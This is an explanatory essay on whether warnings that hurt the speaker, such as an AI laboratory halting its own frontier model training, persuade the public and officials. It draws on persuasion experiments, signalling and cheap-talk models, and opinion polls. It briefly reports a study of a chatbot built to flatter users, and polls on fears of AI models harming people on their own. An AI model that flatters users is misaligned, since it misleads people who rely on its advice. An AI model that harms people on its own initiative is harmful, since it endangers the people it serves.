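# Persuasiveness of warnings that go against the speaker's own interest

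## What counts as a warning against the speaker's interest

A company that finds a danger in its own product can give the same warning whether it keeps selling the product or stops. If it keeps selling, it loses money only if people believe the warning, but if it stops, it has lost money before anyone hears the warning. Psychologists have studied since at least the 1960s whether people find speakers more convincing when the message hurts the speaker. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn the public about them.

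A *warning against interest* is a warning whose speaker will lose money, standing or allies if the audience believes it, or one that the speaker backs with a sacrifice. Both companies above gave such warnings. For an AI laboratory, the obvious sacrifice is a *halt*, a decision to stop, delay or withhold its own training or release of a frontier model (a model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do).

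A real halt can fall between the two companies. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic kept selling the models it already offered.

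Whether a warning persuades people depends partly on *source credibility*, the extent to which an audience believes that a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). An audience can consider a speaker expert but not trustworthy. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* mentions focus groups on medicines in which some people treated drug companies as the official source, while others preferred government agencies and universities because they thought them impartial. An AI laboratory is in much the same position as a drug company, because its staff know its models better than most outsiders do, but its income depends on those models.

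Harm to the speaker's own interest bears on trustworthiness but very little on expertise, since a company can give up a year's revenue over a danger it has misjudged. Experimenters can vary the two separately. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* describes experiments in which the less credible speaker had no knowledge of the topic, and earlier ones in which the speaker was paranoid or drugged. It reports that findings are inconclusive on whether expertise and trustworthiness affect belief differently.

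### Cost, surprise and having no stake

Someone who calls a warning credible may have any of four things in mind: the position goes against the speaker's interests, the speaker has made a sacrifice, nobody expected the speaker to say it, or the speaker has nothing at stake. These often occur together, but their effects differ.

A warning goes against the speaker's interest when the speaker would lose something if the audience acted on it. Persuasion depends on the loss the audience perceives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, appears to argue against his own interest when he says that companies must slow the improvement of the product his company sells. But he also complains that the company's earlier advocacy got it accused of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending the rules in one's own favour. People who make that accusation don't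 see the company as losing anything. When Anthropic floated a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

A speaker who acts against their own interest has already given something up. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the company's latest voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief". Such acts are weaker evidence of belief if they were forced or if the audience can't see them. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier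 Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes is forced to act, and that outsiders have trouble telling which. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the hostile newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The objection is a fair one about halts in general, because most people learn of a halt from the company and have only its statement to go on.

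A speaker who argues against his own interest usually surprises people too, so it is easy to confuse being surprising with acting against his interest. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) separated the two in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*. They gave 66 students at Ohio State University the opening paragraph of a letter about a scholarship, supposedly by a student named Bill Johnston. In some versions, only one student could receive the money, and Johnston, a finalist, argued either for himself or for a rival. In the others, the money would go to a group, and Johnston, who was Black and whose parents had not attended his university, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni.

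Readers were more surprised when Johnston argued for the other side, but they trusted him more only when he gave up his own scholarship. His average trust rating was then 1.86, compared with 0.83, on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated him 0.87 when he argued against his group and 1.36 when he argued for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A follow-up with 48 people, some of whom read about a White writer whose parents were alumni, again found more surprise but no gain in trust. Petty and colleagues suggest that a person who goes against his group seems both selfless and disloyal.

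This is thin evidence for anything about AI companies, but the distinction carries over. A laboratory that halts its own training gives up something of its own. One that calls for the whole industry to slow down is closer to Johnston arguing for the alumni's children, and may get the surprise without the trust. (The fit is loose, since the laboratory would bear part of the industry's loss itself.)

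A speaker with no stake gives up nothing by warning, and people trust such a speaker for a different reason than they trust one who warns against their own interest. A psychology textbook from Macmillan treats these as separate routes to trust. Its example of a speaker who appears to have no stake is the fake online reviewer, whom advertisers pay to write like an ordinary customer, typos included, so that readers see no interest in the sale. A university scientist who warns about AI and owns no shares in any AI company would be an honest example. The definition of a warning against interest doesn't determine whether she would be more or less persuasive than a laboratory that halts its work.

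### Sincerity, danger and policy

A warning can change whether a listener believes the speaker is sincere, believes the danger is real, or supports a policy such as a pause in AI development. A listener can believe the speaker is sincere but wrong about the danger, or accept that the danger is real but think the proposed policy would make things worse.

Amodei is an example of the second. He thinks the risks are serious enough to justify slowing down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A reader who thought him sincere and agreed with everything he wrote would oppose a pause.

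Opinion polls show the same separation on a larger scale. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than two thousand people in each of six Western countries in mid-September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that, depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 45% to 51% backed a pause in developing more powerful systems. At least about 4% of respondents in every country must therefore have seen the risk without backing a pause, even if the lowest figure for risk and the highest for a pause came from the same country. The true share is probably a good deal larger, since some supporters of a pause will have other reasons for wanting one.

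Support also depends on how the question describes the policy. In a survey of 2,051 American adults taken the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but they wanted AI slowed, and very few wanted it stopped completely. A forecast that a halt will raise "support for action on AI" is therefore too vague to be informative unless it specifies the action.

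People can also support a policy while distrusting the companies that ask for it. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026. In the poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be a bad one. The poll also found that 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It can't show whether the companies' warnings produced the 55% support, because it didn't measure what the same people would have thought if the companies had said nothing.

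An experiment on a different kind of warning found a similar gap between what people think of a source and what they do with its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot built to flatter them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three increasingly severe labels. The more explicit labels made people see the chatbot as less objective but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. The comparison is limited because the labels were meant to lower trust in the source, whereas a halt is meant to raise it. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a measured change in trust means influence has changed too.

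### How a source experiment works

The basic experiment keeps the message the same and changes who delivers it. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes one by Heinbach and colleagues, who wrote a news article about superfoods and told some readers that it came from the website of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, and others that it came from the tabloid *Bild*. Readers who thought it came from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* moved further towards the article's view. Both groups read the same text, so its wording can't explain the difference.

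The other requirement is random assignment, which means that chance decides who reads which version. Otherwise, people who already trust a newspaper might end up reading that newspaper's version, and the experimenter could mistake differences between the readers for an effect of the version. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

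*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a useful contrast. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The median estimate of that probability, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. That is a large change, and the event probably caused much of it. But everyone heard the same talk from the same speaker, so the survey cannot show how persuasive the same arguments would have been from a different speaker. The audience also chose to attend an event about AI risk, so it was not a representative sample of the public.

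Persuasion experiments often differ from real life in how people receive a message. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, writes that the usual persuasion study presents detailed arguments to individuals, with very little social contact. In research on social influence, by contrast, people usually learn only what position somebody holds, but they learn it among other people. News of a halt is often closer to the social influence setting. Many people will see a headline saying that a laboratory has stopped, with few of the reasons, and will hear what their friends and their party think of it.

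Researchers usually report the result of an experiment as an *effect size d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes studies with different rating scales comparable. In a second experiment by Petty and colleagues, students read an article in favour of a tuition scheme, by a writer who argued either for his own group or, unexpectedly, for another. When the arguments were strong, readers of the unexpected writer rated the scheme 5.94 on average on a nine-point scale, and readers of the expected one 5.04. The standard deviations were 1.70 and 1.87, or about 1.78 combined, so d is 0.90 / 1.78, or about 0.5. If answers follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from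 the first group would be more favourable than one picked from the second about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

When the arguments were weak, the averages were 4.65 and 4.83 (d ≈ −0.1). The unexpected writer had no advantage, apparently because surprise made people read more closely and notice the weaknesses. A single d for "the effect of the speaker" can therefore hide how much that effect depends on the strength of the arguments. This d also measures surprise at a writer who went against his group, so it should not be applied to a speaker who stands to lose something personally.

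A forecaster usually wants to know how many people change sides, which d does not give directly. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a d of 0.2 would raise an audience's support for a policy from 50% to about 58%, or from 10% to about 14%.

### The prediction to be made

The question is whether a frontier AI laboratory's decision to halt its own work, citing the danger as the reason, would change opinion on AI risk among the public and among elites, meaning officials and other decision-makers. The right comparison is with the same laboratory giving the same warning but continuing its work, because comparing the halt with silence would credit it with any effect the warning alone could have had.

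Assessing a warning against the speaker's interest starts with what the speaker's potential loss can prove, followed by a comparison of the reluctant speaker with a biased one and a neutral one. The next questions are what the audience expected this speaker to say, what hidden motives it may suspect, whether party or group loyalty will outweigh the source's influence, and whether the warning comes from an insider who speaks out or an organisation that acts. Only then is it time to estimate the size of the effect. The estimate has to allow for change over time, since Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources and later came to accept it. The last step is to make separate predictions for the public and for officials, and test them against experiments and polls.

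## Work out what the speaker's cost can prove

A halt is evidence that a laboratory believes its own warning only if a laboratory that didn't believe it would have carried on. A large sacrifice doesn't guarantee this, because a laboratory can lose a great deal by halting and still come out ahead if being believed is worth more to it than what it lost.

Economists call an act a *costly signal* when it is informative because it would not be worthwhile for a sender who lacks the quality or belief it is meant to show. The standard model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), concerns education. An employer can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring. In Spence's example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive one is worth 2, and education makes neither of them better at the job. But an amount of education y costs an unproductive applicant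 y, in effort as well as money, and a productive one only y/2.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so the education raises pay by 1. Unproductive applicants won't get it if y* is more than 1, and productive applicants will if y*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are productive turns out to be correct.

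Education works as a signal only if it costs some people more than others. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing. Spence shows that such a situation can last, with everyone getting the qualification because employers penalise anyone who lacks it, even though it conveys no information.

### When a halt separates sincere laboratories from insincere ones

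The same reasoning applies to a laboratory. Let c be what the halt costs it, and B what it gains from being believed, for instance in reputation or in customers who value caution. A laboratory that sees real danger also gains H, the expected harm that it avoids by stopping. Assume that nobody believes a laboratory that warns and carries on, and set the payoff from carrying on at zero. An insincere laboratory then gets B − c from halting, and a sincere one gets B + H − c. The first stays away from halting if c is greater than B, and the second halts if c is less than B + H. A halt therefore tells them apart only when

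B < c < B + H

Here both laboratories face the same cost c, whereas Spence's applicants face different costs for the same education. The laboratories differ because of H, which makes the sincere laboratory's net cost c − H. If H is zero, no value of c satisfies the condition.

Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how it can fail.

| Case | B | c | H | Insincere laboratory gains | Sincere laboratory gains | Who halts |
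|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 200 | 400 | 500 | −200 | 300 | Only the sincere |
| Cost too small | 200 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 600 | Both |
| Cost mostly recoverable | 200 | 150 | 500 | 50 | 550 | Both |
| Reward for being believed too large | 600 | 400 | 500 | 200 | 700 | Both |
| Cost too large | 200 | 800 | 500 | −600 | −100 | Neither |

In the third case, the halt appears to cost 400, as in the first, but the laboratory recovers 250 because customers wait for the delayed model. A six-week delay like Anthropic's might lose six weeks of revenue or only postpone it. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and it depends largely on whether a rival takes the customers in the meantime.

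In the fourth case, the sacrifice is as large as in the first, but being believed is worth three times as much. Spence makes a similar point about education, which may stop working as a signal if it pays so well relative to its cost that everyone invests heavily in it.

H is the hardest of the three to judge. It includes only harm that the laboratory itself cares about, so it could be small even if the danger to everyone else was enormous. It is also small if rivals would build the same system anyway, because the halt would then prevent very little. When H is small, a laboratory might believe its own warning and still carry on, so failing to halt is weak evidence of insincerity.

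Spence also gives an example in which applicants can buy only one unit of education or three. One unit is too little to deter unproductive applicants, and three are too expensive for productive ones, so no one can use education to signal productivity, even though it costs productive applicants less. Halts may have a similar problem in a close race, where a short delay could cost a laboratory almost nothing and a slightly longer one could lose it the whole market.

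In his model, the employer eventually finds out how productive each worker is and can correct a mistaken belief about education. But people who hear of a halt may never find out whether they interpreted it correctly, because if no disaster follows, they may not be able to tell whether the halt prevented one or none was coming.

The model also leaves out the effect of reputation, because Spence wrote it for applicants who appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A laboratory expects to issue more warnings. If false alarms become known, each one would weaken the next warning, which gives the laboratory a reason to be honest that B, c and H don't include.

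### What words can convey without a sacrifice

A laboratory that warns and carries on may be engaging in *cheap talk*, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can convey rough but not exact information, and can convey more when their interests are closer.

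In the usual textbook example, the danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Only the laboratory knows the value, but the public has to choose the level of precaution. The public wants that level to equal the danger, while the laboratory wants it to be higher than the danger by a bias b, set here at 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wanted.

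Honest reports of exact numbers cannot last. If the public took every number at face value, a laboratory that saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. Once the public learned to subtract 0.1, the laboratory would report 0.7. Vague messages avoid this, because a laboratory that can say only "low" or "high" can't exaggerate slightly.

Suppose "low" means that the danger is below some cut x, and "high" that it is above. The public responds to "low" with precaution of x/2 and to "high" with (1 + x)/2, the middle of each range. A laboratory that sees a danger of exactly x must be indifferent between the two words, so the level it wants, x + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

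x + 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 0.3

The public therefore sets precautions at 0.15 when it hears "low" and at 0.65 when it hears "high". A laboratory at the cut wants 0.4, which is equally far from both.

A third word would not be credible. The equation for the cuts in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) implies that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.4 here. Even if the lowest range had no width, three ranges would take up 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two words would not be credible, and the public learns nothing.

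These are the most informative outcomes, but people may not reach them. There is always another equilibrium in which the public ignores everything the laboratory says, so the laboratory has no reason to say anything meaningful. Wolitzky also gives a case where this is the only equilibrium: the listener has two choices, and the speaker prefers the same one whatever the truth is. A laboratory that always wanted the public alarmed could not warn it credibly by words alone.

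The laboratory in the example wants more precaution than the public does, as its critics suspect when they accuse it of hype. A company with a product to sell might be expected to want less. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) covers a version with that opposite bias, and with b = 0.1 the cut moves to 0.7. "High" now means a danger between 0.7 and 1, and the public responds with precaution of 0.85, compared with 0.5 if it had heard nothing. The same word therefore raises precaution by 0.35 when the speaker tends to understate the danger, but by only 0.15 when the speaker tends to exaggerate it.

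A halt adds a sacrifice to the words. The closest theory concerns "burned money", a loss that the speaker accepts in public. Austen-Smith and Banks studied how burning money lets a speaker convey more than cheap talk can. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, proves their conjecture that these extra possibilities shrink continuously to nothing as the most that the speaker can burn falls to zero. A warning backed by a token sacrifice should therefore convey about as much as words alone.

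### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

A speaker's bias can make one of his messages more useful than the same message from someone neutral. Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision-maker may have good reason to consult advisers who share his own leanings, even if their advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998) applies this to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. When an adviser who usually favours a policy unexpectedly opposes it, he alerts the leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

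Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extend Calvert's model in a form that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a minister must decide on a project whose merit is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1. She likes the idea, so she adds 0.6 to the merit she expects and goes ahead if the total is positive. Her adviser knows the true merit, adds his own leaning, and tells her yes or no.

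A neutral adviser says no whenever the merit is below zero, which is half the time. When he does, the merit averages −0.5. Adding her leaning of 0.6 gives 0.1, so she goes ahead anyway. An adviser who shares her leaning says no only when the merit is below −0.6, which is one time in five. When he does, the merit averages −0.8, so her total is −0.2 and she stops.

His "yes" is correspondingly weaker evidence, because it implies an average merit of only +0.2, compared with +0.5 for the neutral adviser's. An adviser with a leaning above 1 would recommend every project, so asking him would be pointless. Letterie and Swank find that the minister does best with an adviser whose leaning equals her own, not with the most enthusiastic one available.

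If an AI laboratory resembles the enthusiastic adviser, its reassurances deserve little weight and its warnings deserve a good deal. This holds only if the audience thinks the laboratory wants to build and sell. Someone who thinks it profits from alarm should give its reassurances much more weight than its warnings.

### From the laboratory's belief to the danger itself

Even a perfect signal shows only what the sender believes. The job applicants in Spence's model know how productive they are, but a laboratory can be wrong about the danger, so showing that it is sincere does not prove that the danger exists.

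Bayes' rule gives the size of the step. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the danger is real. She thinks the laboratory would halt with probability 0.40 if it is real and 0.05 if it is not. After a halt, she should believe in the danger with probability

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

If she suspected another motive for halting, she might raise the chance of a halt without danger from 0.05 to 0.25. The result would then be 0.12 / 0.295, or about 0.41, because a halt would be only 1.6 times as likely with danger as without it, down from eight times. All the failures in the table that let insincere laboratories halt have this effect.

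The result also depends on where the listener starts. A listener who began at 0.05 and accepted the favourable chances of 0.40 and 0.05 would end at about 0.30, which is where the first listener started.

Honest mistakes also raise the second chance, and no sacrifice can rule them out. Suppose that only sincere laboratories halt, and that they always halt when they see danger. Suppose a laboratory sees danger 80% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. A listener who starts with a 0.30 probability of danger then ends at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or about 0.53, even though she is certain that the laboratory is sincere. To move her further, the laboratory would have to show her that it judges danger well, for example by letting outsiders repeat its tests.

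A laboratory's decision to carry on is also evidence about the risk. If the first listener's belief is 0.30 after she hears the warning but before she knows whether the laboratory will stop, then on the favourable chances, learning that it will carry on should lower her belief to about 0.21. So when we compare a laboratory that halts with one that warns and continues, some of the difference arises because the second laboratory weakens its own warning by continuing.

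These calculations treat the listener's view of the laboratory as fixed, but people revise their view of a source based on what it says. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, ran experiments in which people heard simple claims from various sources. An unexpected claim made people think the source less reliable, and the less reliable they thought it, the less the claim affected them.

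In a model by Bovens and Hartmann, a warning can raise a listener's belief in a danger while lowering her trust in the source. The model assumes that a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one is equally likely to report danger or safety, whatever the truth. If the listener gives the danger a probability of 0.30 and the source a 0.50 probability of being reliable, a report of danger raises the first to about 0.56 and lowers the second to about 0.38. A laboratory's first warning could therefore persuade people somewhat but leave them less willing to listen to its next one.

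This is consistent with Calvert, whose minister knows that projects often turn out badly and so is surprised only by who is objecting. Collins and colleagues studied surprise at the claim itself. Someone who finds dangerous AI far-fetched will feel both kinds of surprise when a laboratory halts its work. Surprise at who is objecting makes the warning more convincing, while surprise at the claim makes it less so.

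### How people respond to penalties, oaths and examples

Real audiences may not reason as these models require. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins proposed that a speaker persuades people when they think he knows the subject and shares their interests. Lupia (2004) lists three outside conditions that can substitute for those qualities: a chance that someone will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and costly effort that the audience can observe. A halt would be an example of such effort.

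Lupia and McCubbins tested the idea by having people predict coin flips, and found support for it. Boudreau and McCubbins, in *Competition in the Courtroom*, had experts with competing positions advise people on problems. The experts' testimony alone didn't bring less sophisticated people up to the level of sophisticated ones, but decisions improved dramatically when the experimenters added penalties for lying or a threat of verification. In laboratory games like these, people can see exactly what a speaker would lose by lying, which they can seldom do with a political statement.

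In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) asked whether the effect holds in politics, where speakers who lie under oath risk a perjury charge. One of his four studies reanalysed a 1998 telephone survey of 1,067 Americans, in which Lupia had found an effect. Some respondents heard that a safety expert had "said" who should manage air traffic control, while others heard that the expert had "testified under oath" about it. Respondents then predicted who would manage it.

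Nyhan's estimates are in standard deviations of underlying opinion, so they can be read roughly like the effect size d. When the expert favoured government management, the oath moved predictions towards the expert's answer by 0.30. But in two similar experiments in the same survey, on car airbags and on premiums for Medicare (the public health insurance programme for older Americans), the overall effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.09, and all could easily have been due to chance.

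Before that reanalysis, Nyhan ran a national survey of 514 people that compared congressional testimony with press releases. When respondents heard only one side, testimony made almost no difference on three of four issues. The exception was a prescription drug proposal from the Democrat Howard Dean. Testimony in its favour raised support by 0.51 among non-Republicans but tended to lower it among Republicans.

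Testimony did sway Republicans on one issue, limits on medical malpractice lawsuits, when it came from the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office and went against the proposal. That suggested an oath might help a neutral speaker. Nyhan then had 283 students read claims that independent experts made either to the press or under oath. The oath's effects on belief in three of the claims were 0.06, 0.10 and −0.04. Finally, he showed 102 people a photograph of a man either taking an oath with his hand raised or speaking at a press conference. The oath photograph changed belief in the claim by −0.02.

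None of these experiments alone can exclude a small effect. For the student who read about air traffic control, for example, the plausible range was −0.12 to 0.32. But together they make a large and general effect of testimony unlikely.

Nyhan attributes this result to how rarely prosecutors charge anyone with perjury, especially over an opinion about policy. If that is right, respondents behaved much as the theory predicts, because a penalty that almost nobody faces doesn't help distinguish honest speakers from dishonest ones. A laboratory that halts its work, by contrast, has already taken a loss. But most people will learn about that loss the way Nyhan's respondents learned about the oath, from a few words in a report, and that may not make it feel real.

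Acts that people can see have a better record as evidence of belief. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009) that learners protect themselves from manipulation by looking for *credibility-enhancing displays*, acts that a person would be unlikely to perform unless he held the belief he professes. Eating a wild mushroom after saying it is safe is one such display.

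Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*. They studied a campaign in 58 American towns, with 1.4 million residents in total, in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to sign up for home solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more households than those who had not.

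Nobody assigned the volunteers to install panels, so the ones who did may have been keener or better organised. The researchers therefore also ran three randomised survey experiments, with 1,805 people in total, and found the effect again. The effect came from what people thought the volunteer believed about solar panels, as Henrich's theory predicts. The study is good evidence that acts reveal beliefs. But the volunteers expected to benefit from the panels they bought, so it is weak evidence about whether an act persuades more when it harms the person doing it.

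In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had Americans read about a researcher who urged people to use less energy, and varied what readers learned about how much energy the researcher used. Readers found a researcher with a large carbon footprint less credible, and were less inclined to cut their own energy use.

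A second paper, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), found that a large footprint also reduced support for the public policies the speaker recommended. Speakers who later cut their footprints regained much of their lost credibility. Participants were responding to written descriptions, and intentions to save energy are easier to change than behaviour. Still, a laboratory that warns about frontier models while training the next one is in a similar position to the researcher with the large footprint, and a halt may help it partly by removing the accusation of hypocrisy.

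## Compare the reluctant speaker with biased and neutral ones

A halt may make a laboratory more persuasive than usual but still no more persuasive than a scientist with nothing at stake. A forecast that a halt "will persuade people" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the comparison.

Bill Clinton used both kinds of source in the first presidential debate of 1996. To attack Bob Dole's proposed $550 billion tax cut, he cited 500 economists and nine Nobel Prize winners. He also said that even Senator Al D'Amato had admitted Dole would have to cut Medicare to pay for the plan. D'Amato co-chaired Dole's campaign and led the Senate investigation of the Clintons' Whitewater property deals. Such a statement is *reluctant testimony*, which comes from a source who would benefit more from saying the opposite or nothing.

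William Benoit and Kimberly Kennedy noted in *On Reluctant Testimony* (1999) that scholars of argumentation praise reluctant sources, while persuasion theorists prefer objective ones.

### Reluctant speakers against biased ones

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) reports the best-known experiment. People read a newspaper interview with a career criminal, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, who argued for stricter courts and heavier sentences in one version and for more leniency in another. Other people read the same arguments from a prosecutor. The researchers measured opinions about the courts, so the experiment tested persuasion as well as trust.

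Aronson described the results in his textbook *The Social Animal*. When Napolitano argued for leniency, he persuaded nobody, and opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was as effective as the prosecutor making the same case.

Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports only that the criminal, Napolitano, was very persuasive, and offers this as an example of people trusting a speaker who has nothing to gain. But Napolitano had a stake in the matter, since stricter courts would have been bad for him. He was much more persuasive than when he argued for leniency, but no more persuasive than the prosecutor, even though a prosecutor who wants stronger courts is arguing for his own side.

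Speaking against his interest therefore made a criminal about as credible as a respected official, although he had started with almost no credibility. If the same thing happens with companies, a laboratory that the public already trusts would gain less credibility from a halt than one that it distrusts.

Two other studies looked at credibility. Koeske and Crano (1968), in *The effect of congruous and incongruous source-statement combinations upon the judged credibility*, studied how the fit between a source and a statement affects the statement's credibility. An oil company that plays down climate change would be a congruous combination, and the same company warning about it would be an incongruous one. Judged credibility is a weaker test of persuasion than the one Walster and colleagues used, because a reader can find a statement credible without changing her opinion.

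In *Politicians and Trustworthiness*, Combs and Keller (2010) found that politicians, whom people tend to distrust, seemed more trustworthy when they acted against their own interest. This finding is closer to a halt than Napolitano's interview is, because it concerns what a politician does. But higher trust in a politician is not evidence that he changed anyone's view of a policy.

### Why the comparison needs a neutral speaker

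It is hard to make a speaker reluctant without changing something else. If the same person argues for the opposite side, the arguments change too, and one side may have better ones. If the argument stays the same but comes from someone else, the two speakers may differ in expertise or likeability as well as in what they stand to gain or lose.

It helps to have each speaker argue both sides. Suppose a chemical company and an independent toxicologist each tell some people that a solvent is dangerous and others that it is safe. The listeners then rate their agreement with what they heard from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

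| Speaker | Says the solvent is dangerous | Says the solvent is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The company that makes it | 8 | 3 |
| An independent toxicologist | 8 | 5 |

The company does 5 points better when it speaks against its interest. But the toxicologist, who has no interest either way, also does 3 points better when she says the solvent is dangerous, so probably 3 of the company's 5 points come from the message and the other 2 from speaking against its interest.

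Her ratings also show where those 2 points arise. The company does no better than she does when it admits the danger, and 2 points worse when it denies it. People are therefore penalising the company for bias when it defends its product, and giving it no bonus for honesty when it doesn't. Without the toxicologist, an experimenter could easily have mistaken the missing penalty for a bonus. (This assumes that people think the two speakers equally expert.)

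Walster and colleagues also had two speakers argue each of two sides, but both speakers had an interest in the outcome. Stronger courts were bad for the criminal and good for the prosecutor. Their experiment can show that interest matters, but not whether reluctance makes a speaker more persuasive or bias only makes a speaker less so.

### Reluctant speakers against neutral ones

*The Credibility of Reluctant Testimony* (Arnold and McCroskey, 1967) compared all three kinds of source. People rated neutral sources as the most credible, reluctant ones as less credible, and biased ones as the least. On this evidence, a speaker who goes against his own interest regains only part of the credibility he loses by having that interest.

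Benoit and Kennedy repeated the comparison with a design meant to correct a flaw in the earlier research. They measured attitudes as well as trust. Reluctant and objective sources both persuaded people more than biased ones did, and did not differ significantly from each other.

They also examined the thoughts that each source prompted, using the cognitive response model, in which people are persuaded less by a message itself than by what they think while they take it in. Biased sources prompted more unfavourable thoughts and fewer favourable ones than either of the others, and people trusted them less. This fits the idea of a penalty for bias, in which people argue back against a speaker with an obvious interest but do so less when he speaks against that interest.

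Both studies found that biased sources do worst, but their results differ on whether a reluctant source does as well as a neutral one. Benoit and Kennedy's better design is a reason to prefer their answer, but it may not fully explain the difference, because Arnold and McCroskey's result concerns credibility, while Benoit and Kennedy's also concerns attitudes. People might trust a neutral source slightly more without being any more persuaded by it.

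An experiment that finds "no significant difference" between the two sources could also easily have missed a small advantage for either one. With 50 people in each group, for example, the margin of error on the effect size d would be about 0.4 in either direction.

Still, neither study found the advantage for reluctant sources over neutral ones that Letterie and Swank's model of biased advice would predict. One possible reason is that the adviser in the model can say only yes or no, so the minister has to work out how bad the project is from who objects to it. If both advisers gave her the same detailed report, she could read how bad the project was and would learn less from knowing who objected. Reluctant testimony in experiments usually includes some of this detail. If this explanation is right, reluctance should matter most when people hear little except who is warning them, as they often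 do when they see a headline about a halt. This is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that varies how much detail people receive.

Until someone does that, a cautious forecaster should expect a laboratory that halts its work to be about as persuasive as an equally expert neutral source, and perhaps slightly less. This assumes the audience sees the halt as going against the laboratory's interest. People who think the laboratory profits from alarm will treat its warning as biased testimony, which did worst in both studies.

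### Choosing the comparison for a laboratory's halt

Comparing a laboratory's halt with a warning it gives while still working shows what the halt adds. The studies of biased and reluctant sources give some reason to expect the halt to be more persuasive, but they don't match this comparison exactly. A warning alone could already hurt the laboratory's sales, so some people will see it as reluctant even without a halt.

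The laboratory's other ordinary statements are mostly announcements and reassurances about its products. Comparing a halt with those statements addresses the broader question of how differently people respond when the laboratory switches from promoting its models to warning about them. The difference in response will probably be larger, but much of it may come from the change of message, as it did with the solvent.

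A separate comparison, with independent scientists, shows whose warning works better. This matters to a legislator who has time for one more witness, or to a campaigner deciding whom to quote. Suppose that 50% of people support compulsory safety tests after a laboratory warns and carries on, 56% after it warns and halts, and 57% after independent scientists give the same warning. The halt adds six points to the effect of the laboratory's warning, but the campaigner would still do slightly better to quote the scientists.

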